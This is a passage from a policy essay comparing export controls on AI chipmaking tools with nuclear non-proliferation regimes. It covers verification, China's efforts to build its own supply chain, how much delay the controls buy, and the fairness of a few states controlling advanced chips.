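Most of these plans borrow from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and how international inspectors check the declarations and look for secret sites. Supplier countries add another barrier through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

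Toolmaking is more concentrated than the manufacture of nuclear dual-use goods. Belfield reports that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Like nuclear plants, advanced fabs are large, expensive and slow to build.

Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards can detect it with instruments, but Ansari points out that they can't detect AI chips this way. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface and tell from the particles how highly uranium was enriched there. A lithography scanner leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors would depend on its logs and on the masks and wafers the fab let them see.

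The civilian trade in chipmaking tools is also much larger than the trade in enrichment equipment, and closer to the forbidden use. Few companies lose much when a government refuses to export enrichment equipment, but toolmakers earn billions from China, and most of the chips its fabs make go into ordinary products.

The comparison with nuclear controls is weakest on the rival's role. The Soviet Union, Washington's main opponent, helped to enforce the nuclear rules as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a founding member of the suppliers' group. Most buyers had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and received access to civilian nuclear technology in return. China has made no promise to limit its AI chips, and under present American rules, accepting inspections would not allow it to buy an EUV scanner. In this respect the tool controls are closer to CoCom's Cold War embargo, which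 the draft treaty also lists as a precedent. CoCom slowed an opponent down but provided no inspection rights.

### A second supply chain

Each refusal gives China another reason to build its own tools, and Chinese firms have been gaining share at home. Ansari warns that verification plans depend on a concentration that China is spending heavily to end, and estimates that the opportunity will close between about 2032 and 2036. Secure monitoring features inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If development started at the end of 2026, the features would finish spreading between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which leaves little or no margin.

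A Chinese supply chain would not by itself make verification impossible. The Soviet Union built its nuclear weapons without American suppliers, and the two countries still agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. A second set of toolmakers and fabs would only about double the number of places to watch, provided both governments opened them. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 28 years after its first nuclear test, and later joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

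The greater loss would be leverage, because other countries could no longer offer China tools in return for inspections or threaten to withhold them. China could also sell its machines to governments that refused to sign. Nuclear technology spread in a similar way. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch firm that worked for the European enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium within about a decade, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Scanners are much harder to copy than centrifuges, so this kind of spread would probably begin with etching and deposition tools.

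The United States could reduce the conflict by selling some tools on condition that inspectors can see how fabs use them. It already does this to a small extent: the December 2024 rules let one listed Chinese chipmaker buy older tools if the seller reports on their use. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors in 2002 and kept its reactor. A country that expelled inspectors from its fabs would likewise keep the scanners, though it would still need spare parts.

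### Whether delay is enough

Some supporters of the controls accept that China will eventually make its own tools but think the delay is worthwhile. Belfield came close to this position in 2024, when he argued that restrictions on chips already gave China every reason to replace foreign suppliers, and that despite heavy spending China remained "years if not decades away" from doing so. China has made quick progress since then, but most forecasts still put a competitive Chinese EUV machine after 2035.

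The argument is stronger for people who expect dangerous AI soon. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that estimate is right, governments would have to negotiate while the supply chain still depended on a few countries, and a Chinese scanner in the late 2030s would come too late to affect the outcome.

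Better algorithms shorten the delay, however. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. China's output of AI computing power in 2026 is perhaps 3.6 per cent of America's, or one twenty-eighth. If Chinese developers could use the same improvements, the time needed to make up a 28-fold difference would be:

at 3 times a year: log 28 / log 3 = 3.0 years

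at 60 times a year: log 28 / log 60 = 0.8 years

This is a crude measure, because American developers would use the same improvements to move further ahead. It suggests that the controls delay China's development of any particular dangerous capability by a few years at most. Those years are valuable if governments use them to negotiate or to make AI safer. If American companies build more powerful systems in the meantime, the same danger may arise just as soon in the United States.

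### Who gave these countries the power

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands can decide who may make advanced chips because their companies built the machines, not because an international body authorised them to. A country can refuse exports from its own territory without a mandate, but that principle gives less support to American claims over Dutch and Japanese machines. It also doesn't settle whether a few governments should keep others from a technology they are still developing themselves.

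Belfield expects an agreement on AI chips to draw a long-standing complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous capability and countries that may not. Ansari reports worries about "AI protectionism" and American dominance, and notes that countries with little computing power would have little say in the rules. Under the proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the chipmaking states would negotiate first. Other countries could then join and receive technical help, or stay out and lose access to advanced hardware. A country without fabs would therefore have to accept or reject terms that others had written.

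In defense of these proposals, Belfield points out that the controls already exist and seem likely to continue, so the realistic choice is whether to let countries escape them by meeting safety standards. The draft treaty would also give members the right to make and own chips under supervision. It rests on the claim that a superintelligent AI built anywhere could kill people everywhere, which would give every country an interest in stopping it. People who doubt that danger have little reason to accept the treaty's restrictions.

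The case for the treaty is stronger than the case for the present controls, because the treaty would also bind the United States. At present, the United States asks China to go without advanced tools but has promised no limit on American AI in return. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, though they have been slow to do so. Requiring the council to approve tool sales by consensus would spread control over these sales more widely, but it would also let any member block a commercial rival's new fab on the pretext of safety.
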